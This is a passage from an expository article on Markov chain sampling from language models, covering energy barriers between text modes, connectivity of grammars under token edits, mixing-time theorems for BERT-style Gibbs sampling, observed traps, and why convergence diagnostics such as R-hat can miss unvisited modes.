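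The three-edit path should stay more fluent in a longer text because "She does it" keeps the subject and the tense. It is an odd remark about a flat, but it is only one sentence, and the next edit repairs it. The barrier to negating a plain verb may therefore still be just a few nats.

### Through a very short text

A path from English to French has to change language somewhere, and it can do so without mixing the two if the text is one word long at that moment:

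- The black cat sleeps
- The black cat
- The cat
- Cat
- Chat
- Le chat
- Le chat noir
- Le chat noir dort

This takes seven edits rather than four, but every intermediate line is a phrase that might serve as a title or caption (Le Chat Noir was a famous Paris cabaret). The proof that *CGMH* can reach any sentence from any other uses the extreme version of this route, which deletes every word.

A short text can be more probable than a full sentence. Suppose a model begins a text with "Cat" one time in 100,000 and, after that word, ends the text one time in 1,000. The text "Cat" then has an energy of 18.4 nats, lower than the 20.7 nats of the one-in-a-billion sentence from the opening example.

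The energies stay low on this route even between long documents. Take a 200-token text in which each token adds 3 nats on average and the end mark adds 2. Deleting the last token makes the text stop in the middle of a sentence, where the end mark might add 12 nats. The energy rises by 7 nats, because the end mark adds 10 more and the deleted token's 3 are gone. Each further deletion removes about 3 nats, so after four deletions the text is more probable than it was at the start. The editor can then delete everything else and write the second document from left to right, with a similar peak of about 7 nats just before the end. The barrier between two equally probable documents is therefore about 7 nats whatever their length, although joining them in the middle could add hundreds.

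For single texts, the strong claim fails quite generally, provided that the sampler can insert and delete and the model gives some reasonable probability to stopping early. But a chain may still hardly ever take this route. Although each long document is extremely improbable, there are so many that together they can have nearly all the probability. In the long run, a chain spends a share of its steps in any group of texts equal to the group's total probability. If a model writes replies of fewer than five tokens once in a million times, a chain can pass through such replies at most once in a million steps on average. The barrier therefore understates the difficulty of crossing here, because the whole route goes through a group of texts that the chain rarely visits, whereas it overstated the difficulty in the example of the mixed reviews because there were many routes.

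The acceptance rule has the same effect at each step. *CGMH* draws a new token from the target's own probabilities for that place, so most of the terms cancel. When the sampler proposes deleting the last token, it accepts with a probability of about

$$A_{\text{delete}}\approx\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(\text{the text stops here})}{p(\text{the text stops one token later})}\right\}$$

where both probabilities assume the tokens that would remain. Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the chain is at "The capital is Paris". If replies stop after "The capital is" once in 100,000 times and stop one token later half the time, the chain accepts the deletion of "Paris" once in 50,000 proposals. If the chain is at "Probably Paris", it can delete "Probably" easily, because "Paris" is a common answer. The same one-word answer is also good French, and inserting "Sûrement" gives "Sûrement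 Paris" (surely Paris).

The short-text route therefore works well when short answers are probable, as they are for simple factual or yes-or-no questions. It doesn't help much with the rum cake recipe. "Bake", "Bake it" and "Bake it slowly" are all grammatical, but a model asked for a recipe will almost never give any of them as its whole reply. In a collection of long articles, texts of one or two words are also too rare for a chain to pass through often.

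The sampler's rules can block the route completely. Gibbs sampling, for example, can't shrink four words to one. Required keywords also limit how short the text can get. Miao and colleagues start an advertisement from its keywords alone and give zero probability to any text missing any of them, so a slogan that needs "BMW" and "sports" can never be shorter than those two words.

### When a network of sentences falls apart

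Examples can refute the strong claim, but to learn how common detours are, we would have to look at all the valid texts of a language at once. Kang, Levi and colleagues did this for an artificial grammar in *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps* (2026). They treat each valid sentence as a point and link two points if the sentences differ in one token. A chain that replaces single tokens can move only along these links, so it can get from one sentence to another only if a series of links connects them.

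Their grammar builds a sentence from the top down. It starts with one symbol, replaces it with a group of $s$ symbols, then replaces each of those in the same way, and so on until the bottom row, which is the sentence. Each level has $v$ different symbols, and each symbol can be replaced by any of $m$ different groups. No two symbols can produce the same group, so every sentence has only one structure. All valid sentences are equally probable, and all other strings have probability zero.

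The important quantity is the rule density, the share of all possible groups that the grammar allows:

$$f=\frac{m}{v^{\,s-1}}$$

With ten symbols and groups of two, there are 100 possible pairs. If each symbol has four rules, 40 of the pairs are valid, so the density $f$ is 0.4. At a density of 1 every string is a sentence, and at low densities most changes to a valid sentence make it invalid.

When one token is replaced, the new token forms a valid group with its neighbours with probability $f$. If that group belongs to a different parent, the parent also has to fit with its own neighbours, and so on upwards. Adding up these possibilities gives an average of $1/(1-f)$ tokens that fit a given position in a very large grammar, including the one already there. At a density of $f = 0.4$ this is 1.67 tokens, so each position has an average of about 0.67 alternatives.

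These few alternatives can still connect a huge number of sentences, because one change can make another possible. The detour above depended on this, since "She" could become "They" only after "likes" had become "liked". Kang and colleagues estimate how many new changes each change opens up. Take two positions whose branches meet $\ell$ levels up. The first change has to alter the structure as far as the level just below the meeting point, which happens with probability $f^{\ell-1}$. A change at the second position has to reach the same level, which contributes $f^{\ell}/(1-f)$. There are $s^{\ell}-s^{\ell-1}$ such positions, so the average number of newly opened changes is

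$$n(f)=\sum_{\ell\ge 1}\left(s^{\ell}-s^{\ell-1}\right)\frac{f^{2\ell-1}}{1-f}=\frac{f(s-1)}{(1-sf^2)(1-f)}$$

The reasoning resembles that for an epidemic. If each change opens more than one other, the possibilities multiply and the links join a large part of the language. If each opens fewer than one, they die out and the network falls into separate pieces. The threshold is the density at which $n(f)=1$. With two children per symbol, this becomes

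$$2f^3-2f^2-2f+1=0$$

and the solution between 0 and 1 is about 0.403. Kang and colleagues also give a simpler approximation for large groups, $1/s-1/s^2$. With ten children it gives 0.090, close to the exact 0.092, but with two it gives 0.25, which is much too low. At 0.25 each change opens only 0.38 others, so the network has already broken up.

This is an estimate rather than a proof, and it applies to infinitely deep structures with unlimited symbols. Kang and colleagues also derived a version for finite grammars and tested it by running Gibbs sampling on 16-token sentences, using the grammar's exact probabilities. In dense grammars the chain eventually lost all resemblance to its starting sentence, but in sparse grammars some resemblance remained however long they ran it.

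The chain took longest to settle near the predicted threshold and settled faster on both sides. In a very sparse grammar, a chain settles quickly because it can reach only a small piece of the network and soon visits all of it. A chain can therefore appear to have finished exploring when it has visited only a tiny part of the language.

Redrawing several tokens at once lets the chain move directly between sentences that differ in more than one place. In grammars with 256-token sentences, the chain got stuck at a density of 0.28 when it redrew one token at a time. At the even lower density of 0.22, redrawing about 35 tokens at a time was enough to make the chain's state independent of where it started. The upper levels of the structure, which affect the most text, still changed more slowly than the tokens. At a density of 0.5, single-token moves worked, and the upper levels changed faster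 than the tokens.

### The test on real text

To find out where real language falls, Kang and colleagues ran similar chains on 256 English passages of 128 tokens each from Dolma, a large collection of text for training language models. They used LLaDA-MoE, a masked diffusion language model, which can fill in many missing tokens over several rounds. Each step, which the researchers call a U-turn, hid a fraction of the tokens at random and had the model fill them in again. The smallest U-turn replaces one token. They ran 64 chains from each passage at various masking fractions.

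The researchers couldn't observe the structure of real text directly, so they used another language model, Mistral 7B, to measure it indirectly. They fed it the original and edited passages and compared its internal signals layer by layer, treating the early layers as a proxy for wording and the deeper ones for more abstract features.

When each step replaced one token, all the signals changed slowly, and the deeper ones changed most slowly. Larger steps sped up all the changes, but the order reversed only when a step replaced about 80% of the passage (roughly 100 of its 128 tokens). A second diffusion model, Dream 7B, gave a similar result. In the artificial grammar, dense languages show this reversal even with single-token moves, so a reversal that needs such large steps suggests a sparse language. Kang and colleagues therefore place natural language in the disconnected region, where single-token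 moves stay within one piece of the network.

The evidence for this is indirect. The chains had to be short because the model's errors accumulated. After about 300 masked tokens in total, perplexity rose sharply, and the passages eventually turned into nonsense. With single-token moves, on average, each position would be redrawn only about 2.3 times in 300 moves, and about a tenth of the positions would never be redrawn. A chain that changes little in that time may be permanently confined or just slow. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers describe the results more cautiously, as consistent with disconnected or only weakly connected dynamics.

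The comparison also depends on how closely English resembles the grammar. Every sentence in the grammar has a tree of the same regular shape and depth, its rules ignore the wider context, and no construction can contain another of its own kind. All the rules for a symbol are equally common, whereas in real language a few patterns are very common and most are rare. Kang and colleagues expect more realistic grammars to shift the thresholds but not change the general picture. That seems reasonable, but they haven't tested it.

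More important for detours, the grammar gives invalid sentences zero probability, whereas a language model gives nearly every string at least a little, so its network of texts never literally splits into disconnected parts. Whether the network appears disconnected depends on how improbable a text must be before we count it as invalid. The study also kept the length of the text fixed, which excludes both the short-text route and any detour that inserts "do" and "not". English could therefore be disconnected when edits can only replace, and still have many fluent detours when they can also insert and delete.

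### Systems that write the sentences in between

Some researchers have trained programs to look for fluent paths. *Text Morphing* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) defines the task as turning one sentence into another through a series of readable sentences, each similar to the one before. In its main example, a restaurant review moves from pork belly to friendly staff through "The pork was very good" and "The staff was very good".

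The training examples came from 30 million sentences in Yelp reviews. Starting from one sentence, a program searched for another that shared more than half of the two sentences' combined vocabulary, then repeated the search from there while moving away from the start. It collected nearly 10 million paths, averaging 6.67 sentences. So there are plenty of fluent paths among short sentences that people wrote. But each path ended wherever the search took it, which is much easier than reaching a chosen sentence.

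To test their trained program, Huang and colleagues used the two ends of paths they had found in this way, and also pairs of sentences chosen at random. They compared it with a variational autoencoder, a program that converts sentences into lists of numbers and back, which can produce sentences from points between two such lists. They measured each step by the share of the two sentences' combined vocabulary that appears in only one of them:

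| Program and test pairs | Average step | Largest step | Fluency score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphing program, ends of known paths | 0.235 | 0.372 | 2.56 |
| Morphing program, random pairs | 0.232 | 0.399 | 3.00 |
| Autoencoder, random pairs, 4 sentences between | 0.489 | 0.688 | 1.92 |
| Autoencoder, random pairs, 10 sentences between | 0.258 | 0.779 | 1.89 |

Replacing one word in a sentence of seven different words gives a step of 0.25, so the morphing program's average step was about the size of a single-token move. Its sentences were less fluent than the autoencoder's, especially between random pairs. If the fluency score is the average surprise per word in nats, the difference between 3.00 and 1.92 lowers the log probability of a seven-word sentence by about 7.6 nats. One of the morphing program's paths includes "the hot and hot dogs were hot and delicious".

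The autoencoder's sentences stayed fluent, but it made larger jumps. With ten intermediate sentences, its average step was nearly as small as the morphing program's, but its largest step replaced most of the words. Neither program combined small steps with high fluency throughout. The step sizes also leave out the gap between the last generated sentence and the target, which can be large. One path stops at "my friend loved the filet mignon" when the target is about a gluten-free crust. Huang and colleagues left open whether such a program could connect any two sentences.

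A newer system, *MorphNLI* (Negru, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025), judges whether one sentence follows from another by breaking the difference into smaller changes. It uses a version of GPT-4o mini to write the intermediate sentences, and each change can replace, remove or insert a whole phrase. Even so, in a sample of about 5,500 pairs, 28% of the paths had no intermediate sentences. Another 12% contained a sentence shorter than both the starting and ending sentences, down from 32% before the researchers removed such paths from the training data. The earlier version thus often took something like the short-text route without being instructed to.

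Negru and colleagues also found that the steps got larger when the two sentences had few words in common. Changing from passive to active voice was especially difficult. One path began with a sentence about a man putting vegetables into a pot and went through "Someone are being put into a pot by a man". They had another model put both sentences into the active voice beforehand, which avoids the change of voice rather than finding a fluent path through it.

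Systems that represent sentences as vectors have improved since 2018, but the middle of the path between two sentences is still a problem. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) shows nine intermediate sentences that all keep the verb "require". It also describes a smoothness score, which divides the distance in meaning between the two ends by the total distance along the path, so a long detour scores low.

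*How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) reports a larger test, on 100 pairs of unrelated 128-token texts. GPT-2 Large scored the text at 101 evenly spaced points on the line between each pair. All four systems did well at the ends and differed most in the middle. Training the number lists together with the program that generates them reduced the peak perplexity to about a third of that of an otherwise identical system. That is a difference of roughly 1.1 nats per token, or 140 nats over a whole text, so the choice of representation can greatly affect how improbable the middle is.

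*Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders* (2026) includes examples of these midpoints. The midpoint between a sentence about a tired tabby cat and one about a tired golden retriever is an otherwise fluent sentence about "a tired golden cat". The midpoint between an argument for expanding protected bike lanes and one for removing them still favours expansion, but supports it with the claim that "safer roads slow emergency injuries". The paper describes such midpoints as recombined phrases rather than averages of meaning. The method produced hybrids here even though it never edits individual tokens.

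## How long a chain stays where it started, and what its samples then show

A fluent detour helps a chain leave a mode only if the chain finds it. The barrier describes only the best path, so to work out how long a chain stays in a mode, we need a measure that counts every way out.

### The share that leaves at each step

That measure is called conductance. Let $S$ be a mode, $\pi(x)$ the share of its steps that the chain spends on text $x$ in the long run, and $P(x\to S^c)$ the chance that the next step from $x$ leads out of the mode. The conductance of $S$ is

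$$\Phi(S)=\frac{\sum_{x\in S}\pi(x)\,P(x\to S^c)}{\sum_{x\in S}\pi(x)}$$

The conductance of a mode is the probability that a chain in the mode leaves it in one step, as *Slow mixing of Glauber Dynamics for the hard-core model* (2012) explains. In the two-phrase example, the chain left "New York" with probability 0.01 at each step, so the conductance of "New York" is 0.01.

A small conductance means slow mixing. By the usual convention, a chain has mixed when the probability of every event is within 1/4 of its long-run value, wherever the chain started. If $S$ has no more than half of the long-run probability, then

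$$t_{\text{mix}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{4\,\Phi(S)}$$

To see why, suppose the chain starts at a text in $S$, chosen with probability proportional to its long-run share. At each step, at most a fraction $\Phi$ of the starting probability leaves, so after $t$ steps at least $1-t\Phi$ is still inside. Before step $1/(4\Phi)$, that is more than three-quarters. The long-run share of $S$ is at most a half, so the chain's probability of being in $S$ is still too high by more than 1/4.

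The bound is 25 steps for "New York" and 125,000 steps in the version where each hybrid has a probability of one in a million.

The bound can be useful even if we know only how rare the texts between two modes are. Suppose English texts have a total probability of one half, and the texts through which a chain could leave English, including hybrids and very short texts, have a total probability of one in a million. In the long run, the chain then leaves English on at most one step in a million. Dividing by the probability of English gives a conductance of at most two in a million, so mixing takes at least 125,000 steps.

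The true time can be much longer than the bound. In the earlier model of 20-token texts in English and French, suppose we separate the texts with more than ten English tokens from the rest. The conductance is then about five in a million, which gives a bound of 50,000 steps, but the chain takes about 4 million steps to get from English to French. The bound is so much lower because the join between the languages drifts back and forth over the halfway line many times, and every crossing adds to the conductance.

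### Why waiting times grow exponentially

To climb a barrier, a chain must draw several improbable tokens before it undoes any of them, and their probabilities multiply. If it climbs 15 nats in three steps of 5, each draw has a probability of about 0.0067, and the probability of all three is about 3 in 10 million. The wait therefore grows exponentially with the barrier, as it did in the two-phrase example.

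Temperature changes the effective height of every barrier. At temperature $T$, a text's probability is proportional to $p(x)^{1/T}$, or $e^{-E(x)/T}$, so all energies are divided by $T$. A temperature of 1 leaves the model as it is, and squaring every text's probability, as in Karan and Du's example of sharpening, corresponds to a temperature of 0.5. The escape time is then roughly $e^{B/T}$, where $B$ is the barrier:

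| Barrier | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nats | 22,000 steps | 150 steps | 12 steps |
| 10 nats | 500 million steps | 22,000 steps | 150 steps |
| 15 nats | 10 trillion steps | 3 million steps | 1,800 steps |

Physicists have long studied such waiting times. Cirillo, Jacquier and Spitoni (2022), in *Metastability of synchronous and asynchronous dynamics*, give the example of a vapour under enough pressure to turn into a liquid. The vapour is metastable, meaning that it can remain a vapour for a very long time before a random fluctuation starts the change. In the theorem they review, as the temperature $T$ approaches zero, $T$ times the logarithm of the expected escape time approaches the barrier height.

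This leaves room for large errors at ordinary temperatures. The escape time also contains a factor that depends on the number of peaks a chain can use. The theorem omits this factor because it matters little near temperature zero, but it can matter a lot at temperature 1. The example of mixed reviews had 184,756 different halfway texts, enough to offset about 12 nats of barrier.

Cirillo and colleagues also describe a typical crossing. In their main example, each site of a square grid is either plus or minus and tends to match its four neighbours, with a slight overall bias $h$ towards plus. If every site starts at minus, small patches of plus appear and usually shrink again, because sites on the edge of a patch differ from some of their neighbours. A patch grows only after its sides reach a critical length of about $2/h$, which is seven sites when $h$ is 0.3. At low temperatures, the whole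 grid therefore changes through the growth of one large patch rather than the merging of many small ones.

Text may behave similarly where each token depends on many others. A chain that has translated three words of a paragraph will probably translate them back, but once it has translated most of the paragraph, it will probably finish.

### Two theorems for BERT-type models

Sana and colleagues proved one theorem about when Gibbs sampling on a masked model is fast and another about when it is slow. In both, the chain divides the model's score for each candidate token by a temperature $\tau$ before turning the scores into probabilities.

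The fast-mixing theorem depends on how strongly tokens influence one another. Let $c_{ij}(\tau)$ be the most that changing the token at position $j$ can alter the probabilities at position $i$. The researchers measure this by total variation distance, which is 0 when the probabilities stay the same and 1 when the old and new candidates don't overlap at all. The total influence on a position is the sum over all the others, and $\alpha(\tau)$ is the largest such total:

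$$\alpha(\tau)=\max_i\sum_{j\ne i}c_{ij}(\tau)$$

If $\alpha(\tau)$ is less than 1, the number of steps needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the long-run distribution is at most

$$t_{\text{mix}}(\varepsilon)\ \le\ \frac{n}{1-\alpha(\tau)}\left(\ln n+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens. For a 20-token text with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=1/4$, this is about 175 steps.

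We can see how a chain loses its dependence on the starting text by running two copies from different texts. Both copies redraw the same position at each step, and we give them the same new token as often as the probabilities allow. If each position differs between the copies with probability at most $d$, a redrawn position differs with probability at most $\alpha d$. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the copies become more alike with each round of redrawing, until neither text depends on where it started. Higher temperatures help because they flatten the probabilities, which weakens every influence.

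The slow-mixing theorem applies to a basin, in which every token that holds the text in place leads its rivals by a margin. If the smallest margin is $\Delta_*$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, the chance of leaving in one step is at most $|V|\,e^{-\Delta_*/\tau}$. This is also a limit on the basin's conductance. If the basin has no more than half of the long-run probability, it follows that

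$$t_{\text{mix}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{4|V|}\,e^{\Delta_*/\tau}$$

The exponential has the same form as in the physicists' result, with the margin in place of the barrier. But the margin concerns only a single edit, so the theorem can miss barriers that a chain climbs in several small steps.

### From slow to fast as the temperature rises

Sana and colleagues ran pairs of matched chains on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, to find where real models change from slow to fast mixing. They started each pair from two unrelated web passages and counted the steps until the two texts were identical. At low temperatures, this usually didn't happen within 10,000 steps. The texts began to match quickly at a temperature of about 1.5 to 2, and somewhat higher for longer texts. A quick match shows that the chain no longer depends on its starting text. Failure to match is weaker evidence of slow mixing, because matched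 chains can take longer to reach the same text than a single chain takes to mix.

The BERT experiment used another model to convert each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how soon a chain moved a fixed distance from its start. At temperature 1.4, the median time grew in proportion to $n\ln n$ across the lengths tested, as does the upper limit in the fast-mixing theorem. This test measures how fast a chain loses its original meaning, but a chain could lose it quickly and still miss most of the other modes.

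At temperature 0.01, a passage about rabies vaccination hardly changed in 10,000 steps, and at 0.1 it kept much of its meaning for thousands of steps. Above 2, the chains produced nonsense such as "easiest reeling coin Lung". Raising the temperature helps a chain cross incoherent text by making such text more probable, which also makes the samples worse. At the temperatures where mixing is fastest, few samples would be useful for studying fluent answers.

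The fast-mixing theorem can't be used to locate this change. By changing tokens in a 14-token sentence, the researchers estimated that $\alpha$ is at least 1.04 at temperature 10 and at least 0.94 at temperature 11. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at or below temperature 10, although the chains were already mixing quickly at around 2. It gives no guarantee at 11 either, because the true $\alpha$ could be higher than 0.94. $\alpha$ is defined as the worst case over every possible context, and in some contexts, such as "Papua New Guinea", one token almost completely determines another.

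### Seventeen traps

The 30 chains that produced the row of full stops each ran for 10,000 steps at temperature 1. Sana and colleagues searched them for traps, stretches where the meaning stays nearly the same, though a word may still change now and then. They found 17, which lasted from 150 to 4,950 steps and averaged 671. Together the traps took up about 11,400 of the 300,000 steps, or 4%. Excluding the row of full stops, the average trap lasted about 400 steps.

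The table lists some of these traps. The margin is the current token's score minus the score of the best alternative, so it is negative when a different token scores higher.

| Trapped text | Steps | Average margin | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A row of 15 full stops | 4,950 | 9.14 | 7.46 |
| "winners were awarded 2 points, while" | 1,200 | 4.12 | −1.06 |
| "theme song for jesus christ superstar" | 650 | 5.44 | 0.56 |
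| "it took me a moment to figure out" | 350 | 5.78 | 0.01 |
| "population density was (approx.) 7.5" | 300 | 9.23 | −0.22 |

Only four of the 17 traps met the condition in the slow-mixing theorem, because in the other 13 at least one token was not the model's first choice. The sentence about winners lasted for 1,200 steps because most of its other words were hard to change. In another chain, four traps shared the template "the population density was … per square mile", and the chain moved among them for over 3,000 steps in total. A mode can therefore contain several traps, so a chain that leaves one trap may still be in the same mode.

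For the full stops, the theorem's lower limit on the mixing time is

$$\frac{e^{7.46}}{4\times 30{,}522}\approx 0.014\ \text{steps}$$

where 30,522 is the size of BERT's vocabulary. This is correct but useless, since the chain stayed for 4,950 steps. Much of the looseness comes from the vocabulary size, because the proof treats every other token as though it were as probable as the best rival. At temperature 1, the margin would have to exceed 11.7 for the limit to reach even one step. At temperature 0.5, the same row of full stops gives about 25 steps.

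The probabilities give a better estimate. Each full stop had a probability of at least 0.997, so the chain should have changed one at most once in 333 steps on average. The chain stayed where it started for much longer, which suggests that changes were even rarer or that the chain usually reversed them.

The researchers write that the average margin correlates better with how long a trap lasts than the smallest margin does, but this isn't apparent in the eight traps they list. The sentence about population density has the highest average margin of the eight, yet it lasted the shortest time. Apart from the full stops, neither margin seems to be a good guide to duration.

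They also studied texts of 100 tokens in which at least 90 are exclamation marks. They generated 200 texts with exactly 90 exclamation marks in random places and calculated for each the average change in that count after one step. At temperature 1, the median increase was 0.066 and the smallest was 0.024. The largest possible increase is 0.1, because the chain picks one of the ten other tokens only once in ten steps. A chain that starts to leave this group is therefore pulled back. The researchers conclude that the escape time grows exponentially with the length of the text. That is plausible, but their argument requires this pull across a range of counts, and they tested only one count at one length.

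### What energy means when probabilities conflict

The theorems about BERT don't assume that its token probabilities fit a single distribution over texts. In the test described at the beginning, these probabilities conflicted by about 0.7 nats for each pair of edits. The chain still has definite long-run frequencies, so we can define a text's energy as minus the logarithm of its long-run frequency. But we can't calculate this energy by adding up the changes along a path, because different paths between the same two texts can give different totals.

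The conflict may be larger over many edits. Reversing the order of seven replacements takes 21 swaps of neighbouring edits. If each swap changes the total by 0.7 nats and all the changes have the same sign, the totals for the two orders differ by about 15 nats. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel and the totals differ by about 4 nats. A barrier of 5 nats calculated from BERT's probabilities may therefore not be real, while one of 50 nats probably is.

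Conductance avoids this problem because it uses the chain's actual long-run frequencies. *Slow mixing of Glauber Dynamics for the hard-core model* points out that the conductance bound holds even for chains that are not reversible. A reversible chain moves from one text to another as often as it moves back, which is guaranteed if the token probabilities fit a single distribution. Cirillo and colleagues note that the results on escape times also extend to non-reversible chains. So we can still speak of modes and escape times on BERT, even though the barrier heights are approximate.

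The conflict also means that two samplers can get different results from the same model, so findings about what BERT tends to write depend partly on the sampler. Yamakoshi and colleagues compared Gibbs sampling on BERT with a Metropolis–Hastings chain whose target adds up the gap-filling scores. Word-frequency rankings correlated with those in BERT's training text at 0.75 for Gibbs sampling and 0.48 for Metropolis–Hastings. People also rated the short sentences from Gibbs sampling about 15 points more natural on a scale of 0 to 100.

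### Do chains spend most of their time in incoherent text?

If incoherent text were always a barrier, a chain on BERT should keep its starting topic for a long time. Sana and colleagues found that it usually doesn't. They started ten chains on each of five topics and ran them for 10,000 steps at temperature 1. A classifier then scored how well the text matched its original topic, where 0.11 would mean no preference among the nine topics on offer:

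| Starting topic | Score at the start | Score after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.68 | 0.07 |
| Health | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Technology | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Sport | 0.76 | 0.20 |

The chains also visited new subjects. None had started on politics, but in 46 of the 50 the score for politics rose above 0.11 at least once. If these texts had 20 tokens, as was usual in the study, each chain redrew every token about 500 times, so it had many chances to change topic. The texts were also all short and in English, so the result doesn't show whether a chain could get from English to French, or from a refusal to an answer.

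The researchers suggest that chains quickly leave coherent text and spend most of their time in incoherent text, where tokens have less influence on one another. This would explain why BERT mixes so much faster than the theorem guarantees. Each incoherent text may be very improbable, but there are enough of them to outweigh the coherent ones. If a typical coherent text is a trillion times more probable than a typical incoherent one, but there are a thousand trillion incoherent texts for each coherent one, a chain spends 99.9% of its steps in incoherent text. The hard part of moving between two fluent modes would then be finding the second mode, rather than entering the incoherent text between them.

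The ratings that Yamakoshi and colleagues collected suggest that this is overstated, at least for short sentences. On a scale of 0 to 100, 11-token sentences from their Gibbs chains averaged about 67, compared with 78 for Wikipedia sentences of similar length. For 37-token sentences, the averages were about 53 and 74. Sentences from a simple program that chose each word from the previous four scored below 20. The chains' sentences were thus a little odd when short and clearly worse when long, but far from random words. The ratings also fell steadily as the chains moved away from their starting Wikipedia sentences.

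These chains included occasional restarts, which may have kept the text more natural than an uninterrupted chain would have. But the decline with length fits the idea that incoherent texts increasingly outnumber coherent ones as texts get longer.

Some of the traps are incoherent, and others are fluent but false. One of the longer examples from Sana and colleagues is the claim that people in 20th-century England made "ornamental guacamole" by filling wooden sauce jars with vegetables. This claim lasted from step 2,000 to step 10,000.

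### One sentence for 5,000 passes

Runs of 10,000 steps can't reveal traps that last more than 10,000 steps. Yamakoshi and colleagues ran their chains for up to 50,000 passes, where each pass redraws as many tokens as the sentence contains. Without restarts, a chain sometimes kept the same sentence for 5,000 passes in a row. For an 11-token sentence, that is 55,000 redraws, more than five times the length of the runs in which the row of full stops appeared.

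A sentence has to be extremely stable to last that long. If each token in a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.99 given the others, the sentence has less than a 1% chance of surviving 47 passes unchanged. For an 11-token sentence to have a 1% chance of surviving 5,000 passes, its tokens need an average probability of about 0.9999. The tokens in names such as "Papua New Guinea" can have probabilities this high.

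The researchers fixed this by occasionally restarting the chain. On each pass, the program had a 0.001 probability of blanking out the whole sentence and filling it in again. The long periods without change then disappeared. The researchers also discarded the first 1,000 passes and kept only one sentence every 500 passes after that, so that successive samples would be nearly independent.

Restarts prevent a chain from getting stuck, but they don't ensure that it visits each mode in the right proportion. After a restart, the mode it enters depends on which tokens it happens to draw first. Suppose English should make up 80% of the texts and French 20%, but a chain starting from blanks is equally likely to end up in either. If crossings between them are very rare and restarts are frequent, nearly half of the chain's samples will be French.

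### When five chains agree on the wrong answer

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a model answers a question in French. The true rate is 20%, and the other 80% of answers are in English. A chain takes a million steps on average to get from English to French. The researcher runs five chains of 10,000 steps each, all starting from English answers.

If the chance of leaving is the same at every step, each chain has a 99% chance of staying in English for the whole run. The chance that all five do so is

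$$\left(e^{-10{,}000/1{,}000{,}000}\right)^5\approx 0.95$$

The researcher will therefore probably find that 100% of the answers from all five chains are in English. The chains agree because they started in the same mode, so their agreement makes the result look more reliable than it is.

If the chains move easily among English answers, their samples accurately show the vocabulary, length and content of those answers. They are still not a representative sample of all the model's answers.

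Running the chains for somewhat longer doesn't help much. In the long run, a chain crosses from French to English as often as from English to French. Since it spends only a quarter as much time in French as in English, each stay in French is a quarter as long, 250,000 steps on average. A chain started in French takes about 230,000 steps to meet the usual standard for mixing, which allows an error of 0.25. A chain started in English meets it at once, without having produced a French answer, because leaving out a mode with a probability of 20% is an error of only 0.2.

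Rare modes are especially easy to miss. Suppose 1% of a model's replies belong to an unusual mode, and a chain leaves that mode after 10,000 steps on average. Because crossings in and out balance, the chain enters the mode only about once in a million steps. Someone who runs a chain to look for rare behaviour could easily conclude that it doesn't exist.

### Checks that miss the problem and checks that find it

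The most common check compares several chains by a number called $\widehat{R}$, or the Gelman–Rubin diagnostic. *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization* (2019) describes it as the standard deviation of some quantity over all the chains pooled together, divided by the typical standard deviation within a single chain. If the chains have mixed, the two are nearly equal, so $\widehat{R}$ is close to 1. But it is also close to 1 if all the chains are stuck in the same mode.

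*Revisiting the Gelman-Rubin Diagnostic* (2018) demonstrates this with five chains that all started in the same one of two modes. The Gelman-Rubin check indicated convergence after 4,100 steps, before any chain had found the other mode. The threshold was about 1.0016, already far stricter than the commonly used 1.1, so a stricter threshold would not have solved the problem. The paper concludes that the check "cannot possibly detect" this kind of failure.

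Other checks that use only the samples have the same weakness. Plots of a chain's progress look steady, and its samples soon become unrelated to earlier ones, because the chain moves freely within its mode. The acceptance rate doesn't help either, since a Gibbs chain accepts every step.

Starting the chains in different modes makes the problem visible. Suppose three of the five chains start in English and two in French. There is about a 90% chance that none of them crosses, in which case the researcher sees three chains with only English answers and two with only French. The researcher can then tell that the chains haven't mixed, but not what the true proportions are. Pooling the samples gives 60% English only because three of the five chains started in English.

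The quantity compared also has to differ clearly between the modes. Suppose English answers average 20 words and French ones 24, with a standard deviation of 5 in each language. With three English chains and two French ones, $\widehat{R}$ for answer length is about 1.07, below the usual threshold of 1.1. $\widehat{R}$ for the share of French words in each answer would be enormous. Yamakoshi and colleagues took the good precaution of starting their chains from both probable and improbable sentences, but they compared the chains by BERT's score, which can be similar for chains in different modes.

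*The MCMC convergence graph* (2026) extends this kind of check by calculating $\widehat{R}$ for every pair of chains and linking the pairs that agree. The linked groups show which chains have explored the same region. In one example, six chains split into a group of two and a group of four. The method is useful when nobody knows in advance which chains are in which mode, but it can't find a mode that no chain has visited, and the sizes of the groups don't indicate how probable the modes are.

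A test can sometimes detect a missing mode even when no chain was started in it. *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2019) describes four chains that were stuck in the same mode and passed the usual checks. A test by Dixit and Roy, which uses the target's probabilities as well as the samples, showed that the chains had missed 88% of the distribution. This test would be hard to use on long texts, because there are so many possible texts that even a well-mixed chain covers only a tiny fraction of the total probability. Low coverage could therefore mean either a missing mode or a short run.

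When we can recognize the modes, the most direct check is to count crossings between them. We label each sample as English or French and count how often the chain goes all the way from one to the other, ignoring brief departures. In the 20-token example, only one in 38 departures from English reached French, so counting every mixed text as a crossing would greatly exaggerate how well the chain moves between the languages.

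If a chain never crosses between the two languages, its samples contain no information about their proportions. Even a few crossings leave a large uncertainty. A single chain in this example would need about 26 million steps, with about 20 crossings in each direction, to estimate the share of French answers with a standard error of five percentage points. An ordinary left-to-right program could reach the same precision with 64 independent answers.

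## Moves that change many tokens at once

The left-to-right program needed only 64 answers because it writes each one from scratch, while the chain has to turn one answer into the next a token at a time. If these small moves trap the chain, it should escape sooner when it can change several tokens at once.

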